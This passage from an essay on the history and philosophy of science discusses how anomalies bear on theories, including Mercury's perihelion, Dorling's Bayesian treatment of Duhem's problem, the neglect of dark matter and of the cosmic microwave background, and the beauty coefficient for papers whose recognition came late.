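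Like X-rays, the moon's acceleration posed almost no threat to accepted theory. It still mattered because it showed that the Earth's rotation, which astronomers used as their standard clock, was slowing.

A failed prediction can even make a theory more probable. Dorling's example is the Einstein–de Haas experiment, which tested the idea that magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents. The result matched the prediction except that it was off by a factor of two. Physicists still counted it in the theory's favour, because without such currents they would hardly have expected anything like it. They attributed the factor of two to some unknown cause. It turned out to be an effect of relativistic quantum mechanics, which nobody yet knew, so the discrepancy was no reason to reject the idea of circulating currents.

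### Uranus and Mercury

Uranus and Mercury both departed from their predicted paths, and Le Verrier proposed that an undiscovered planet was pulling on each. He was right about Uranus, where the planet was Neptune, but no such planet was affecting Mercury.

After William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, astronomers realised that others had recorded it as a star as early as 1690. The old and new positions did not fit a single orbit. The error reached 60 arcseconds, although observers could then measure to within 5. People suggested many causes. Krajnović's *The contrivance of Neptune* (2016) mentions a collision with a comet, which could not explain why the orbit kept changing. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (Berche and Medina, 2024) quotes Le Verrier's list, which includes a resisting ether, a large moon, an unknown planet and a law of gravity that was less exact far from the sun.

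The German astronomer Friedrich Bessel tested a change to the law. He supposed that Saturn might pull on Uranus as if it had a different mass from the one with which it pulls on the sun, but he concluded that the idea did not work. Le Verrier thought that astronomers should alter the law of gravity only after exhausting every other cause, according to Laskar (2017), in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*. He and Adams separately calculated where an unseen planet would have to be. On 23 September 1846, observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of Le Verrier's position. (Both men had its distance wrong, and the Harvard mathematician Benjamin Peirce called the discovery a "happy accident".)

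Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the sun, slowly moves round. In 1859 Le Verrier found that it moved 38 arcseconds a century more than he could explain. Simon Newcomb raised the figure to 42.95 in 1882, as Ni (2005) recounts in *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity*. In a later accounting by Berche and Medina, the perihelion advances by 5,599.7 arcseconds a century as seen from the Earth. The slow wobble of the Earth's axis accounts for 5,025.6 of these, and the pull of the other planets for about 531.5. That leaves 42.6, with an uncertainty of about one.

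Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, closer to the sun than Mercury, which became known as Vulcan, but nobody found it. In 1915 Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity predicted an extra advance of about 43 arcseconds without a new planet. By then astronomers had known about the anomaly for 56 years. Many people had tried to explain it, so it had not been neglected.

An astronomer in 1860 could not have told from the two anomalies alone that one came from a missing planet and the other from a fault in Newton's theory. If anything, the success with Neptune was a good reason to expect Vulcan. *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence* (Lahav and Massimi, 2014) describes how philosophers have argued over the two cases. Karl Popper, who thought scientists should try to refute their theories, said that proposing Neptune sheltered Newton's theory from refutation. Imre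 Lakatos thought such protection legitimate when it leads to new predictions that come true. By that standard, Neptune counted in favour of Newtonian research and Vulcan against it, but astronomers could not know this until they had searched for both planets.

Sometimes the faulty auxiliary assumption is only a number. In the late 1980s, some researchers used small errors in the predicted path of Uranus to calculate the position of another planet. *Gravitational Anomalies in the Solar System?* (Iorio, 2014) explains that the errors were a fraction of an arcsecond, about the size of known faults in the observations, and that the calculations had used an inaccurate mass for Neptune.

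### Objections to the probabilities

Mayo calls Dorling's exercise a "homework problem" because he starts from the conclusion scientists reached and looks for probabilities that produce it. If we swap the theory (T) and the auxiliary (H) throughout, including in the assumptions about rivals, the same arithmetic makes the theory improbable and leaves the auxiliary probable, so the calculation cannot establish which version is correct. She also questions the prior of 0.9, which leaves only 0.1 for all the alternatives to Newton's theory combined, including those nobody had thought of.

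Dorling's defenders can reply that his conclusion holds under large changes in the priors. With T at 0.9 and H at 0.99, T falls only to 0.75, while H drops to 0.165. The estimate of 1/50 can also be debated on physical grounds, so nobody can simply choose it to suit the answer. But it also has to cover theories nobody had conceived, which in 1859 included general relativity, and the physics of the 1850s was a poor guide to those. Hartmann (2024), in *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science*, defends the Bayesian approach in general but accepts that a theory nobody has conceived has no prior probability of its own.

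Mayo's criticism of the figure for H is harder to answer. In her view, the moon's anomaly showed only that nobody had ruled out an error in H, which is much weaker than showing that H was false. Dorling's model exaggerates the case against H because it contains only one auxiliary. Suppose we add a 10 per cent chance of a mistake in the algebra or the eclipse records, and assume that such a mistake would explain the mismatch just as well as an unknown influence on the Earth would. The probability of T ends up at 0.898, almost exactly as before, but that of H falls only to 0.13, so the astronomer is much less sure where the error lies.

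The philosopher Michael Strevens objected in 2001 that the standard solution begs the question. Someone who thinks Duhem's problem has no solution denies that we can say how an observation bears on T and H separately, yet Dorling's relative probabilities already contain judgements about exactly that. Strevens proposed using only the fact that T and H cannot both be true. If the two are independent, this gives:

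new probability of T = p(T) × (1 − p(H)) / (1 − p(T) × p(H))

With priors of 0.9 for T and 0.6 for H, the probability of T falls to 0.78 and that of H to 0.13. We got the same figures by supposing that all rivals produce the effect, and swapping the priors again swaps the results. A defender of Dorling can answer that Strevens's formula leaves out evidence that astronomers had about the rivals. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis*, which compares the two models, also favours Dorling's.

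Mayo's own solution is to test the auxiliary assumptions separately. One set of photographs from the 1919 solar eclipse disagreed with Einstein's prediction of how far the sun bends starlight, and astronomers argued over whether a distorted mirror was to blame. Arthur Eddington, who believed in Einstein's theory, used a detailed analysis of the data to argue that the mirror was at fault, without relying on his opinion of the theory.

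Tests like this can also go into Dorling's calculation, where they show how an anomaly can eventually bring down a theory that survived it at first. Take Mercury, and let H now mean that there is no unseen matter near the sun. Keep the original priors and the 1/50 for the sake of illustration. Then suppose that astronomers make several independent searches, each with a 95 per cent chance of finding the matter if it exists, and find nothing:

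| | Newtonian theory (T) | No unseen matter (H) |
|---|---|---|
| After the anomaly | 0.897 | 0.003 |
| After one failed search | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| After two | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| After three | 0.04 | 0.96 |

The anomaly is very weak evidence against the theory while unseen matter remains a good explanation. It becomes strong evidence once that explanation has failed two or three times.

The real searches for Vulcan were much less clear-cut. *Prehistory of Transit Searches* (2018) mentions an 1879 list of supposed sightings of unknown bodies crossing the sun between 1761 and 1865, so a believer in Vulcan could point to apparent successes. The hypothesis could also change. When no planet turned up, Newcomb and others suggested a ring of dust or asteroids. According to *Testing Big Bang Nucleosynthesis*, such a ring would have disturbed the orbits of Mercury and Venus in ways that conflicted with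 observation.

Until 1915, astronomers who gave up Newton's law of gravity because of Mercury would also have had nothing better to use for the rest of the solar system. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall showed that Mercury's orbit would come out right if gravity weakened with distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of exactly 2. But the same change spoiled the predictions for other planets.

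## Why unexplained facts often wait for a theory

Astronomers knew that Mercury's motion was a problem long before Einstein solved it, but other unexplained facts were familiar for decades or centuries without troubling most people who knew them. Lightman and Gingerich argue that some of these were cases of retrorecognition, in which researchers ignore a fact, or accept it as a given, until a new theory explains it.

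Ptolemy's astronomy is the clearest example. He placed the Earth at the centre and had each planet move on a small circle, which travelled round a larger one. Mars, Jupiter and Saturn are always nearest the Earth when they are opposite the sun. Nothing in Ptolemy's geometry requires this, so he had to make each small circle turn at exactly the right rate. If the Earth and the other planets orbit the sun, the pattern follows automatically. According to Lightman and Gingerich, the first person to remark on how odd Ptolemy's assumption was was Gemma Frisius, an astronomer of the generation after Copernicus.

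### The flatness problem

Their main modern example concerns the expansion of the universe, which gravity slows down. Cosmologists compare the two effects with a ratio called Ω (omega):

Ω = gravitational energy / kinetic energy of expansion

In the standard model of the time, the universe eventually collapses if Ω is greater than 1 and expands forever if Ω is less than 1. If Ω is exactly 1, the universe is "flat" and expands just fast enough to avoid collapsing.

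In 1992 the best measurements put Ω at about 0.1, and cosmologists were confident that it lay between 0.1 and 10. Any difference from 1 grows as the universe expands, so Ω must have been much closer to 1 in the past. While matter dominates, the gap between 1/Ω and 1 grows in proportion to the universe's size. If Ω is 0.1 today, 1/Ω is 10 and the gap is 9. When the universe was a thousandth of its present size, the gap was 0.009, so Ω was 0.991. According to Lightman and Gingerich, at the earliest moment physicists can discuss, Ω must have equalled 1 to within about one part in 10⁵⁹. The Big Bang model allows any starting value and does not explain why Ω began so close to 1.

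Robert Dicke, a physicist at Princeton, raised the problem in 1969, but for years few cosmologists thought it serious. Charles Misner later explained that he "just couldn't see how to play with those equations". In 1981 Alan Guth proposed that the universe went through a very brief burst of extremely rapid expansion, called inflation, which would have driven Ω towards 1 whatever its initial value. Misner and many others then accepted that the balance needed explaining. Guth had argued in an appendix to his paper that the problem was real.

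The astronomer Margaret Geller was not persuaded that the balance needed explaining. She said that there is only one universe, so nobody can say which starting values were probable. Inflation offers an explanation of the balance but does not show that one was needed, so it does not answer her objection.

### The fit of the continents

The coasts of South America and Africa look like matching jigsaw pieces, and decent maps showed this by the early seventeenth century. Around 1800 the German naturalist Alexander von Humboldt suggested that the lands around the Atlantic had once been joined. Half a century later Antonio Snider-Pellegrini added fossil evidence and a far-fetched account of how the continents had separated. Osmond Fisher, who wrote one of the first geophysics textbooks, proposed a geological mechanism in 1881. Few geologists took these proposals seriously, because most believed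 that land could move only up and down.

In 1912 Alfred Wegener made a much more careful case for what he called continental drift. The idea remained controversial until the mid-1960s, when magnetic patterns in the rocks of the ocean floor provided convincing evidence for it. The theory of plate tectonics followed, in which slow currents inside the Earth move huge plates that carry the continents.

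This history only partly supports the thesis. Geologists had heard the right explanation several times before they agreed that there was anything to explain. They knew of no force that could move a continent. Lightman and Gingerich themselves date the convincing magnetic evidence to before plate tectonics supplied one, so new measurements helped cause the change in opinion that Lightman and Gingerich credit to the new theory.

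The molecular biologist Gunther Stent described Wegener's difficulty better. In 1972 he called a discovery premature if nobody can connect its implications to accepted knowledge by a series of simple logical steps. His main example was Oswald Avery's finding in 1944 that genes are made of DNA. Biologists knew of it, but most thought DNA was too monotonous a molecule to carry hereditary information. Retrorecognition applies to people who see nothing to explain, whereas Stent was describing people who see a claim but can do nothing with it, which was Misner's position by his own account.

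### Zwicky and the Coma cluster

Dark matter is unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity and now think makes up about 80 per cent of all matter. Histories of it usually begin with the Swiss astronomer Fritz Zwicky's work on the Coma cluster of galaxies. Zwicky (1933), in *The Redshift of Extragalactic Nebulae*, listed the speeds of eight of its galaxies, which ranged from 5,100 to 8,500 kilometres a second. Edwin Hubble and Milton Humason had already noticed the wide spread, as Bertone and Hooper point out in *A History of Dark Matter* (2016), but Zwicky used it to estimate the cluster's mass.

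He relied on the virial theorem, which relates the speeds of objects in a stable group to the gravity that holds them together. For matter spread evenly through a sphere, it gives:

mean square speed = (3/5) × G × mass / radius

where G is the gravitational constant. Beyne and Marinoni (2026), in *Dark Matter in Zwicky's Cosmology*, set out the figures he used: 800 galaxies, each with the mass of a billion suns, within a radius of a million light years. The formula then predicts a typical speed of 80 kilometres a second.

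The observed spread was about 1,000 kilometres a second, and that was only the motion along the line of sight. If the galaxies move equally in all three directions, their mean square speed is three times the square of this figure. The mass needed to hold them rises in the same proportion as the mean square speed:

3 × (1,000 / 80)² ≈ 470

Zwicky wrote that the density had to be at least 400 times what the visible matter implied.

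Most of the factor of 400 came from a mistake about distance. Astronomers calculated a galaxy's distance by dividing its recession speed by the Hubble constant, which Zwicky took to be 558 kilometres a second per megaparsec (3.26 million light years). The modern value is near 70, so his distances were about eight times too small. His estimate of the cluster's total mass was proportional to its radius, so it was also eight times too small. But his estimate of the visible matter depended on how much light the galaxies gave off, which goes up with the square of distance, so it was 64 times too small. The ratio of total mass to visible matter was therefore eight times too large. The astronomer Sidney van den Bergh (1999), in *The Early History of Dark Matter*, reduces the 400 to about 50.

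He adds that none of the early authors thought of lowering the Hubble constant to shrink the discrepancy, because of Hubble's great prestige. The constant's accepted value was an auxiliary hypothesis, like those in the moon's case, and it was badly wrong, but correcting it still left a large anomaly. The early estimate of the spread in speeds came from only eight galaxies and was uncertain by about a third, but it was close to a modern measurement of 1,082 kilometres a second.

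### Few replies before the late 1950s

Sinclair Smith found a similar discrepancy in the Virgo cluster in 1936, and Hubble wrote that it seemed "real and important", but little else followed. Van den Bergh's *A Short History of the Missing Mass and Dark Energy Paradigms* (2000) tabulates citations to Zwicky's 1933 paper from 1945 onwards. There were 2, 6, 5 and 2 in the first four periods, and 63 and 71 in the last two. Eight of the 63 give the same wrong page number, which seven authors apparently copied from a 1977 review without looking at the original.

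Van den Bergh searched the *Astrophysical Journal* for 1934 to 1944 by hand and found three citations of Zwicky's paper, two by Zwicky himself and one by Smith, so Beyne and Marinoni are not quite right that nobody cited it for 25 years. Zwicky's choice to write in German for a little-known Swiss journal can't fully explain the neglect. Smith published in English in the *Astrophysical Journal*, and hardly anyone mentioned him either at a 1961 conference on these clusters.

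Some of the silence reflected reasoned disagreement. In 1940 the Swedish astronomer Erik Holmberg called a large mass of dark material in clusters "an unlikely assumption". In 1954 Martin Schwarzschild argued that the available data were consistent with mass being distributed like light within galaxies, and that the figure for Coma was very uncertain because the cluster's mass and brightness had been measured so poorly. Van den Bergh thinks this influential paper delayed the acceptance of dark matter by about a decade. Schwarzschild's doubts about Coma were reasonable, given how wrong the distances had been.

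The neglect of a 1959 paper by Franz Kahn and Lodewijk Woltjer is harder to excuse. The Andromeda galaxy is approaching our own. If the two formed close together and then moved apart, gravity must have pulled them back. Kahn and Woltjer calculated that this would take about twenty times the mass of the stars in both galaxies. The astronomer Ken Freeman (2013), in *Slipher and the Nature of the Nebulae*, calls the argument simple and correct, and is surprised that it had almost no effect. He suspects that there was no theory into which such a large mass would fit. Kahn and Woltjer do not seem to have known about Zwicky's or Smith's work.

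### How separate puzzles became one

From the late 1950s, astronomers argued about galaxy clusters. *How Dark Matter Came to Matter* (de Swart, Bertone and van Dongen, 2017) describes how the Armenian astrophysicist Viktor Ambartsumian proposed in 1958 that the clusters were flying apart, which would mean the virial theorem did not apply. Critics replied that the clusters would then have broken up long ago. By the early 1970s, other proposals included ionised gas, dwarf galaxies, black holes, massive neutrinos, a change to the law of gravity and observational error. Geoffrey Burbidge, a leading astronomer, said the choice was a "matter of taste".

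Meanwhile, other astronomers had found that in several galaxies, gas far from the centre did not orbit more slowly than gas closer in. It should have if most of a galaxy's mass lies where most of its light does, just as the outer planets orbit the sun more slowly than the inner ones. In 1970 Freeman mentioned possible undetected matter in an appendix to a paper. Vera Rubin and Kent Ford found that speeds in Andromeda stayed fairly constant far from its centre, but they drew no conclusion about unseen mass. A group at Cambridge studied the same galaxy and found that speeds fell with distance, as expected.

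De Swart and colleagues argue that astronomers connected these puzzles because they had a new reason to care about mass. The discovery of quasars in 1963 revived interest in cosmology, and many physicists moved into astronomy. Among American astronomy staff with doctorates, the share who had earned them in physics rose from 26 per cent in 1966 to 45 per cent in 1970. Many theorists favoured a universe with enough matter to halt its expansion, which required Ω to be at least 1, but the visible matter in galaxies gave a value of about 0.01.

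In 1974 two teams, one at Princeton and one in Estonia, combined evidence from different scales and concluded that galaxies were far heavier than they looked. Both estimated that galaxies supplied about a fifth of the matter needed for Ω to equal 1. The Princeton team thought this was close enough to suggest agreement, but admitted that some people believed in a universe with Ω equal to 1 for "essentially nonexperimental reasons".

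A theory can get people to take a fact seriously even if the theory is wrong. The preference that drew attention to dark matter was partly mistaken. By 2000, measurements suggested that the universe was nearly flat, but that matter of all kinds supplied only about a third of its total density. The rest was dark energy, which makes the expansion speed up. Freeman gives another example. In 1973 two of the Princeton authors calculated that a spinning disc of stars would form a central bar unless a heavy halo of unseen matter steadied it. This gave astronomers a theoretical reason to expect halos, but they now know most discs do have bars.

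It is hard to say how much the theories contributed, because the data were also improving. Freeman thinks the evidence from rotating galaxies was not secure until about 1978, when high-quality radio measurements became available.

### Did Zwicky's contemporaries ignore dark matter?

Two recent papers question whether the usual story describes the 1930s at all. Beyne and Marinoni argue that Zwicky did not regard his result as an anomaly. In 1932 Albert Einstein and Willem de Sitter had proposed a simple model of a flat universe that needed about a thousand times more matter than Hubble could account for with luminous galaxies. Zwicky wrote that dark matter might make up the difference. On this reading, he was looking for a large amount of unseen matter and found roughly that much.

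Zwicky's words count against part of Beyne and Marinoni's account. He called the result surprising, and in van den Bergh's translation he described the speeds in Coma as "an unsolved problem". But he could have had a use for dark matter and still been puzzled by the amount. Beyne and Marinoni are more convincing about what happened next. Smith's work on Virgo made no connection with cosmology, so later readers had a discrepancy without the theory that had made it useful. If they are right, Zwicky's result was easier to connect with accepted ideas in 1933 than in 1950.

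Allzén (2024), in *Dark Matter*, objects to the continuous history that Bertone and Hooper trace from the early twentieth century to the present. Until at least the late 1950s, astronomers also used "dark matter" for material that blocks starlight. Robert Trumpler used it in 1932 to explain a dark patch in the Milky Way. Jan Oort estimated the amount of dark matter from the motions of stars and used that estimate to work out how much light it might absorb. Modern dark matter does not absorb light, so it cannot be the same substance.

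In 1937 Zwicky suggested that the unseen mass in galaxy clusters might be cool stars, solid bodies and gas. Colleagues who paid him little attention were ignoring a claim that clusters held more ordinary dim material than expected, not the idea of an unknown particle, which nobody had proposed. Physicists have since searched for such a particle for over thirty years without finding one, so the account of what Zwicky observed may change again.

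### Slipher's redshifts

Freeman set out to write about another neglected discovery, Vesto Slipher's measurements of the speeds of spiral nebulae, but changed his mind. Slipher made them in the 1910s at the Lowell Observatory in Arizona. We now know that these nebulae are galaxies. By 1915 he had measured fifteen. Thirteen were moving away, and their average speed was about 25 times that of stars in the Milky Way. Slipher thought this favoured the theory that the spirals were separate systems of stars far outside our own. The Danish astronomer Ejnar Hertzsprung had told him in 1914 that the question was settled.

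The distance to the spiral nebulae stayed in dispute until 1925, and Freeman believes that the main reason was a series of mistaken measurements. From 1916 Adriaan van Maanen, at the Mount Wilson Observatory, reported that photographs taken years apart showed spirals rotating. If an object is far away, visible rotation means a very high speed. Zwicky calculated that at Hubble's distance of 900,000 light years, van Maanen's figures for the spiral Messier 33 implied rotation at about 33,000 kilometres a second, a tenth of the speed of light. Incomplete measurements from the galaxy's spectrum suggested about 50 kilometres a second. Anyone who trusted van Maanen had to conclude that the spirals were much closer than Hubble's distance.

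Slipher's colleagues had a theory ready and knew about his results, so neither retrorecognition nor prematurity explains the delay. As with the South Pole ozone readings of 1983, an error by a respected observer, in this case van Maanen, made a correct measurement look doubtful, but van Maanen's error lasted much longer. In 1933, eight years after Hubble used variable stars to show that Andromeda lay far outside the Milky Way, Zwicky still called the conflict with van Maanen's results a serious problem.

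### Unequal counts in 1928

Physicists in the 1920s had recently learned that electrons behave like waves, and Richard Cox and two colleagues at New York University wondered whether these waves could be polarised, as light can. They bounced electrons from radioactive radium off two gold targets in turn, through a right angle each time. *When an experiment is crucial?* reports that they counted fewer electrons on one side than on the other. After a long analysis they attributed this to polarisation, but they cautiously titled their 1928 paper "Apparent evidence of polarization in a beam of β-rays". Cox's student C. T. Chase continued the work and confirmed that the counters were sensitive to the electrons' speed, which gave sceptics a possible fault to blame.

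Nobody looked for what the unequal counts meant. Physicists assumed that nature treats a process and its mirror image alike, a principle called conservation of parity. In 1956 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang suggested that this principle might fail for the weak interaction, the force behind this type of radioactivity, and stated that no experiment had tested whether parity was conserved there. *Scientific Spirit of Chien-Shiung Wu (2025)* describes the test that followed, in which Wu and her collaborators lined up the spins of cobalt nuclei and found that unequal numbers of electrons came out along the spin and against it. Few had expected this result. According to *The Weak Force (2009)*, Wolfgang Pauli offered to bet a very high sum on equal numbers, and Richard Feynman lost a 50-dollar bet.

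Electrons from such decays mostly spin in a left-handed sense around their direction of travel. When one bounces off the first gold target at a right angle, its direction changes more than its spin does, so the spin points partly sideways. The second target deflects more of these electrons to one side than to the other. If decay produced left-handed and right-handed electrons equally, equal numbers would go to each side.

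*Neutrino, parity violation, V-A* (2018) treats Cox's and Chase's results as clear evidence of parity violation and says Lee and Yang were wrong to think no such evidence existed. Lee and Yang probably missed it because the papers were about polarisation and could not have used the later terms that would have marked them as relevant. The philosopher of physics Allan Franklin, who examined the episode in 1979, called it a "nondiscovery".

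The result is a good example of prematurity in Stent's sense. Chase followed it up, and there was no theory of the weak interaction for it to contradict until Enrico Fermi proposed one in the 1930s, so "neglected" is a poor word for the result as people saw it in 1928.

### Is it sensible to wait?

A scientist who cannot connect a fact to anything else has little idea what to do with it. The astrophysicist Arthur Eddington advised against placing "overmuch confidence" in observations before theory had backed them up. Freeman finds the remark irritating but thinks it describes how people behave. Astronomers responded immediately to the discovery of pulsars in 1967, probably because theorists had been discussing neutron stars since 1934. In the case of the Coma cluster, waiting also kept astronomers from building on a figure that was eight times too large.

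But some useful work needs no theory. Freeman asks why nobody followed Zwicky by measuring nearby groups of galaxies, which would have been much easier to study than Coma. Those measurements could have shown earlier whether the discrepancy was real, even if nobody knew what caused it.

Waiting can also delay the theory itself, as one of Lightman and Gingerich's examples suggests. Bodies of different weights fall with the same acceleration because the mass that resists a push equals the mass on which gravity acts. Newton tested this with pendulums filled with materials including gold, salt, wood and wheat, and later experimenters confirmed it to a few parts in a billion. His theory gave no reason for the equality, and most physicists accepted it as a given. In 1911, four years before he completed general relativity, Einstein complained that the foundations of physics had no place for the law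 of equal acceleration. He then built his theory around it, so recognising the anomaly before he could explain it helped him find the explanation.

Dicke and Wegener also saw a problem before most of their colleagues accepted a solution. Retrorecognition therefore describes scientific communities better than it describes the individuals who change their minds. Little is lost if most researchers wait for a theory, as long as a few do not. Lightman and Gingerich chose cases in which an explanation eventually arrived, so their list can't show how often those few succeed. It would leave out anyone who spent a career on what was only a coincidence.

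A fact that nobody can use yet may be valuable later if people can find it. Physicists could have done little with Cox's counts in 1928. By 1956 Lee and Yang were looking for that kind of evidence but did not know it existed.

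## How published results fail to reach the people who could use them

Cox's counts appeared before any theory could explain them. Other results have gone unused even though a theory that explained them was also in print, because nobody had connected the two. The best-known case is the cosmic microwave background, a faint radio glow left over from when the whole universe was hot and dense. Physicists predicted it in 1948, and several researchers had detected its effects by 1961, but nobody matched a prediction to a measurement until 1965.

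The expansion of the universe has cooled the cosmic microwave background to about 2.7 kelvin, just above absolute zero. This radiation is easy to miss because it arrives almost equally from every direction. Wilson explains in *The Cosmic Microwave Background Radiation* (1978) that radio astronomers usually point an antenna at a source, then at the sky beside it, and subtract one reading from the other. This removes noise from the ground, the air and the equipment, but it also removes any glow that is the same in both places.

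### A prediction that few physicists remembered

Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman predicted the cosmic microwave background in 1948 while working with the physicist George Gamow on the origin of the chemical elements. They calculated that its temperature should now be about 5 kelvin. Kosowsky, in *The Cosmic Microwave Background*, notes that they did not suggest anyone could detect it. Over the next decade the group's estimates ranged from 3 to 50 kelvin, which may have made the prediction look less certain than it was. Colleagues told Alpher and Herman that detecting the radiation would be impossible, according to *Inflation and the Cosmic Microwave Background*.

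The colleagues were probably wrong. In 1946 the American physicist Robert Dicke had measured radio noise from the atmosphere and reported that any background from space must be below 20 kelvin. Kellermann, Cordes and colleagues report in *The exploration of the unknown* (2009) that David Wilkinson, who later worked with Dicke, said Dicke could have detected the background then with the simple equipment he had built.

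In the early 1960s Dicke, by then at Princeton, reached the idea of leftover radiation by a different route and asked his former student James Peebles to work out its properties. Neither man knew that Alpher and Herman had already predicted its temperature, as *Historical Aspects of Post-1850 Cosmology* (2014) recounts. The Princeton group's paper explaining the 1965 discovery did not credit Alpher, Herman or Gamow, according to *Ralph A. Alpher, George Antonovich Gamow, and the Prediction* (2014).

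### Measurements that nobody connected with the prediction

| Year | Result | Why it led nowhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | Andrew McKellar found that cyanogen molecules between the stars behaved as if they were at 2.3 kelvin | Nobody knew of a process that would warm them |
| 1955 | Émile Le Roux surveyed the sky and found 3 ± 2 kelvin in all directions | Nobody saw what it meant |
| 1957 | Tigran Shmaonov reported 4 ± 3 kelvin in all directions | His supervisor offered no explanation |
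| 1959 | Engineers at Bell Laboratories found their receiver about 3 kelvin too noisy | They blamed the antenna and the amplifier |
| 1961 | Ed Ohm, also at Bell Laboratories, found an excess of 3.3 kelvin | The excess was within his errors |

The uncertainties in Le Roux's and Shmaonov's measurements were nearly as large as the readings, so neither result was good evidence on its own that the sky gave off background radiation. A reader could reasonably move on unless they knew that Gamow's group expected a background of a few kelvin, which would have been a reason to repeat the measurement more carefully.

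Shmaonov was a doctoral student at the Pulkovo Observatory near Leningrad. One of his supervisors, Semyon Khaikin, could not explain the signal but told him to publish it because it might be very important, according to Zakharov (2025) in *Nearly forgotten results in development of physical cosmology*. Zakharov suspects that Khaikin knew of Gamow's prediction and kept quiet about it. Gamow had stayed abroad without permission, and Soviet physicists avoided citing him. Official philosophy also rejected an expanding universe, and Khaikin had already lost posts in Moscow after colleagues accused him of promoting idealism.

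These were good reasons to stay silent, but they do not show that Khaikin had made the connection. Zakharov points to a Soviet article that discussed Gamow's predictions, but it dates from 1963, six years after Shmaonov's paper. Shmaonov left astronomy and went on to work in laser physics. According to Kosowsky, nobody recognised what Shmaonov had measured until 1983.

At Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, the excess was hidden in the engineers' noise calculations. They expressed a receiver's noise as a temperature, added up the expected noise from the air, the antenna and the electronics, and compared the total with what they measured. Ohm was working with a 20-foot horn antenna that received signals reflected by the Echo satellite. Wilson recalls in *Two astronomical discoveries* that Ohm expected 18.9 kelvin and consistently measured 22.2. But Ohm allowed an error of 2.2 kelvin on the measurement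 and about 3 on the expected total, so any value from 20 to 21.9 was compatible with both. He concluded that the true figure lay in that range, which left no excess to explain.

In 1959 his colleagues had made their own figures balance by assigning 2 kelvin to radiation from the ground, although the antenna should have picked up less than a tenth of a kelvin from it. Two similar excesses are better evidence than one, but both receivers came from the same company and used the same type of amplifier, so they might have shared a fault.

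Ohm's paper appeared in the *Bell System Technical Journal*, where, as with Chubachi's ozone report, few of the people who needed it would look. Two Soviet cosmologists, Andrei Doroshkevich and Igor Novikov, did find it. According to *History and Problems of the Standard Model in Cosmology* (2023), they were the first to state in print, in 1964, that the leftover radiation was detectable. They were looking for evidence of it, and Ohm's paper contained some. But Kellermann and colleagues report that Doroshkevich and Novikov mistranslated the paper and concluded that the excess came from the atmosphere.

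By then Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson had converted Ohm's antenna for astronomy. They compared it directly with a source cooled in liquid helium, so uncertainty about the amplifier could no longer obscure the excess. They expected the antenna to read 3.3 kelvin and got about 7.5. They ruled out the atmosphere, New York City and the Milky Way as sources, and removed a pair of pigeons from the horn, but most of the excess remained.

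After almost a year, Penzias mentioned the problem to the radio astronomer Bernard Burke during a phone call about something else. Burke had heard from a friend about a lecture by Peebles on radiation from a hot early universe, and he suggested contacting Dicke's group. Once astronomers knew about the radiation, they could use McKellar's result too. Three groups independently realised that the cyanogen molecules could be used to measure the radiation's temperature, and got about 3 kelvin.

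### Resistance and reputation

In 1961 the American sociologist Bernard Barber published a study of why scientists resist discoveries. According to *Forsaking your own* (Mir and Ausloos, 2025), the reasons he gave included conflict with accepted science of the day, professional specialisation and the discoverer's standing among scientists.

Conflict with accepted ideas may have mattered in the Soviet Union. Specialisation better explains most of the other failures. It kept researchers apart, and hardly anyone was hostile. Ohm was working on satellite communications, McKellar was studying light absorbed between the stars, and Alpher and Herman were calculating how nuclear reactions formed the elements. They had little reason to read one another's work, just as Kahn and Woltjer had little reason to know Zwicky's work on dark matter.

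Cosmologists put up little resistance once the result reached them. Wilson was surprised by how quickly the astronomers he spoke to accepted it, and he remembers only a couple of challenges to the measurements. He thinks it helped that the rival steady-state theory, in which the universe had no hot beginning, was already failing to fit observations, and that Bell Laboratories had a reputation for good science.

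Well-known scientists get more credit and attention than unknown ones for similar work. In 1968 another sociologist, Robert Merton, named this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have much receive more. Mir and Ausloos cite a 1970 study by Stephen Cole, who found that a paper's reception depended on its quality but that the author's reputation also affected whether others accepted it.

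The Matthew effect explains little about why the prediction was forgotten. Alpher had only just finished graduate school under Gamow, but the Princeton group also overlooked Gamow, who was famous. In 1948 Gamow had added the eminent physicist Hans Bethe, who had done none of the work, to a paper with Alpher so that the names would sound like alpha, beta and gamma.

Citation researchers model the Matthew effect by making a paper's chance of gaining a new citation proportional to the number it already has. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) point out in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* that in such models, a paper either starts collecting citations early or never collects many. Researchers need a way to measure late recognition to see how often real papers depart from this pattern.

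### The beauty coefficient

In 2004 the Dutch researcher Anthony van Raan used the name "sleeping beauties" for papers that get few citations for years and then suddenly get many. He described each paper by how long it was rarely cited, how many citations a year it got during that period, and how many a year it got just afterwards. Counting sleeping beauties this way requires choosing a cut-off for each quantity.

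Ke and colleagues replaced the three quantities with a single score, the beauty coefficient B. On a graph of a paper's yearly citations, they draw a straight line from the year of publication to the year with the most citations. For each year up to the peak, they take the height of the line minus the actual citations, and divide it by the actual citations or by 1, whichever is larger. B is the sum of the results:

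B = sum from t = 0 to t = m of (L(t) − c(t)) / max(1, c(t))

L(t) = c(0) + (c(m) − c(0)) × t / m

Here c(t) is the number of citations in year t after publication, m is the peak year and L(t) is the height of the line.

Suppose a paper gets no citations in years 0 to 9 and 20 in year 10. The line rises by 2 a year, so the gaps between it and the actual citations in years 0 to 9 are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18. Each gap is divided by 1. The gap in year 10 is zero, so B is 0 + 2 + 4 + … + 18 = 90. If the paper had got 2 citations in each of the first ten years, the gaps would be slightly smaller and the divisor would be 2, giving B = 40.5. A paper scores zero if its citations peak in the first year or rise by the same amount each year until the peak.

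A large burst of citations and a very long wait can produce the same score. For a paper with no citations before its peak, the formula reduces to c(m) × (m − 1) / 2, so 2 citations in year 91 also give a score of 90. B also leaves out citations after the peak.

Ke and colleagues randomly shuffled the citations in a large set of physics papers, keeping them in a possible time order. The highest score for delayed recognition in the shuffled data was 30, while one paper from 1951 scored 1,722 in the real data. A simulation in which papers with more citations attracted more new ones also produced a much smaller range of scores than the real data. This tendency, known as the Matthew effect, therefore does not account for late bursts of citations on its own.

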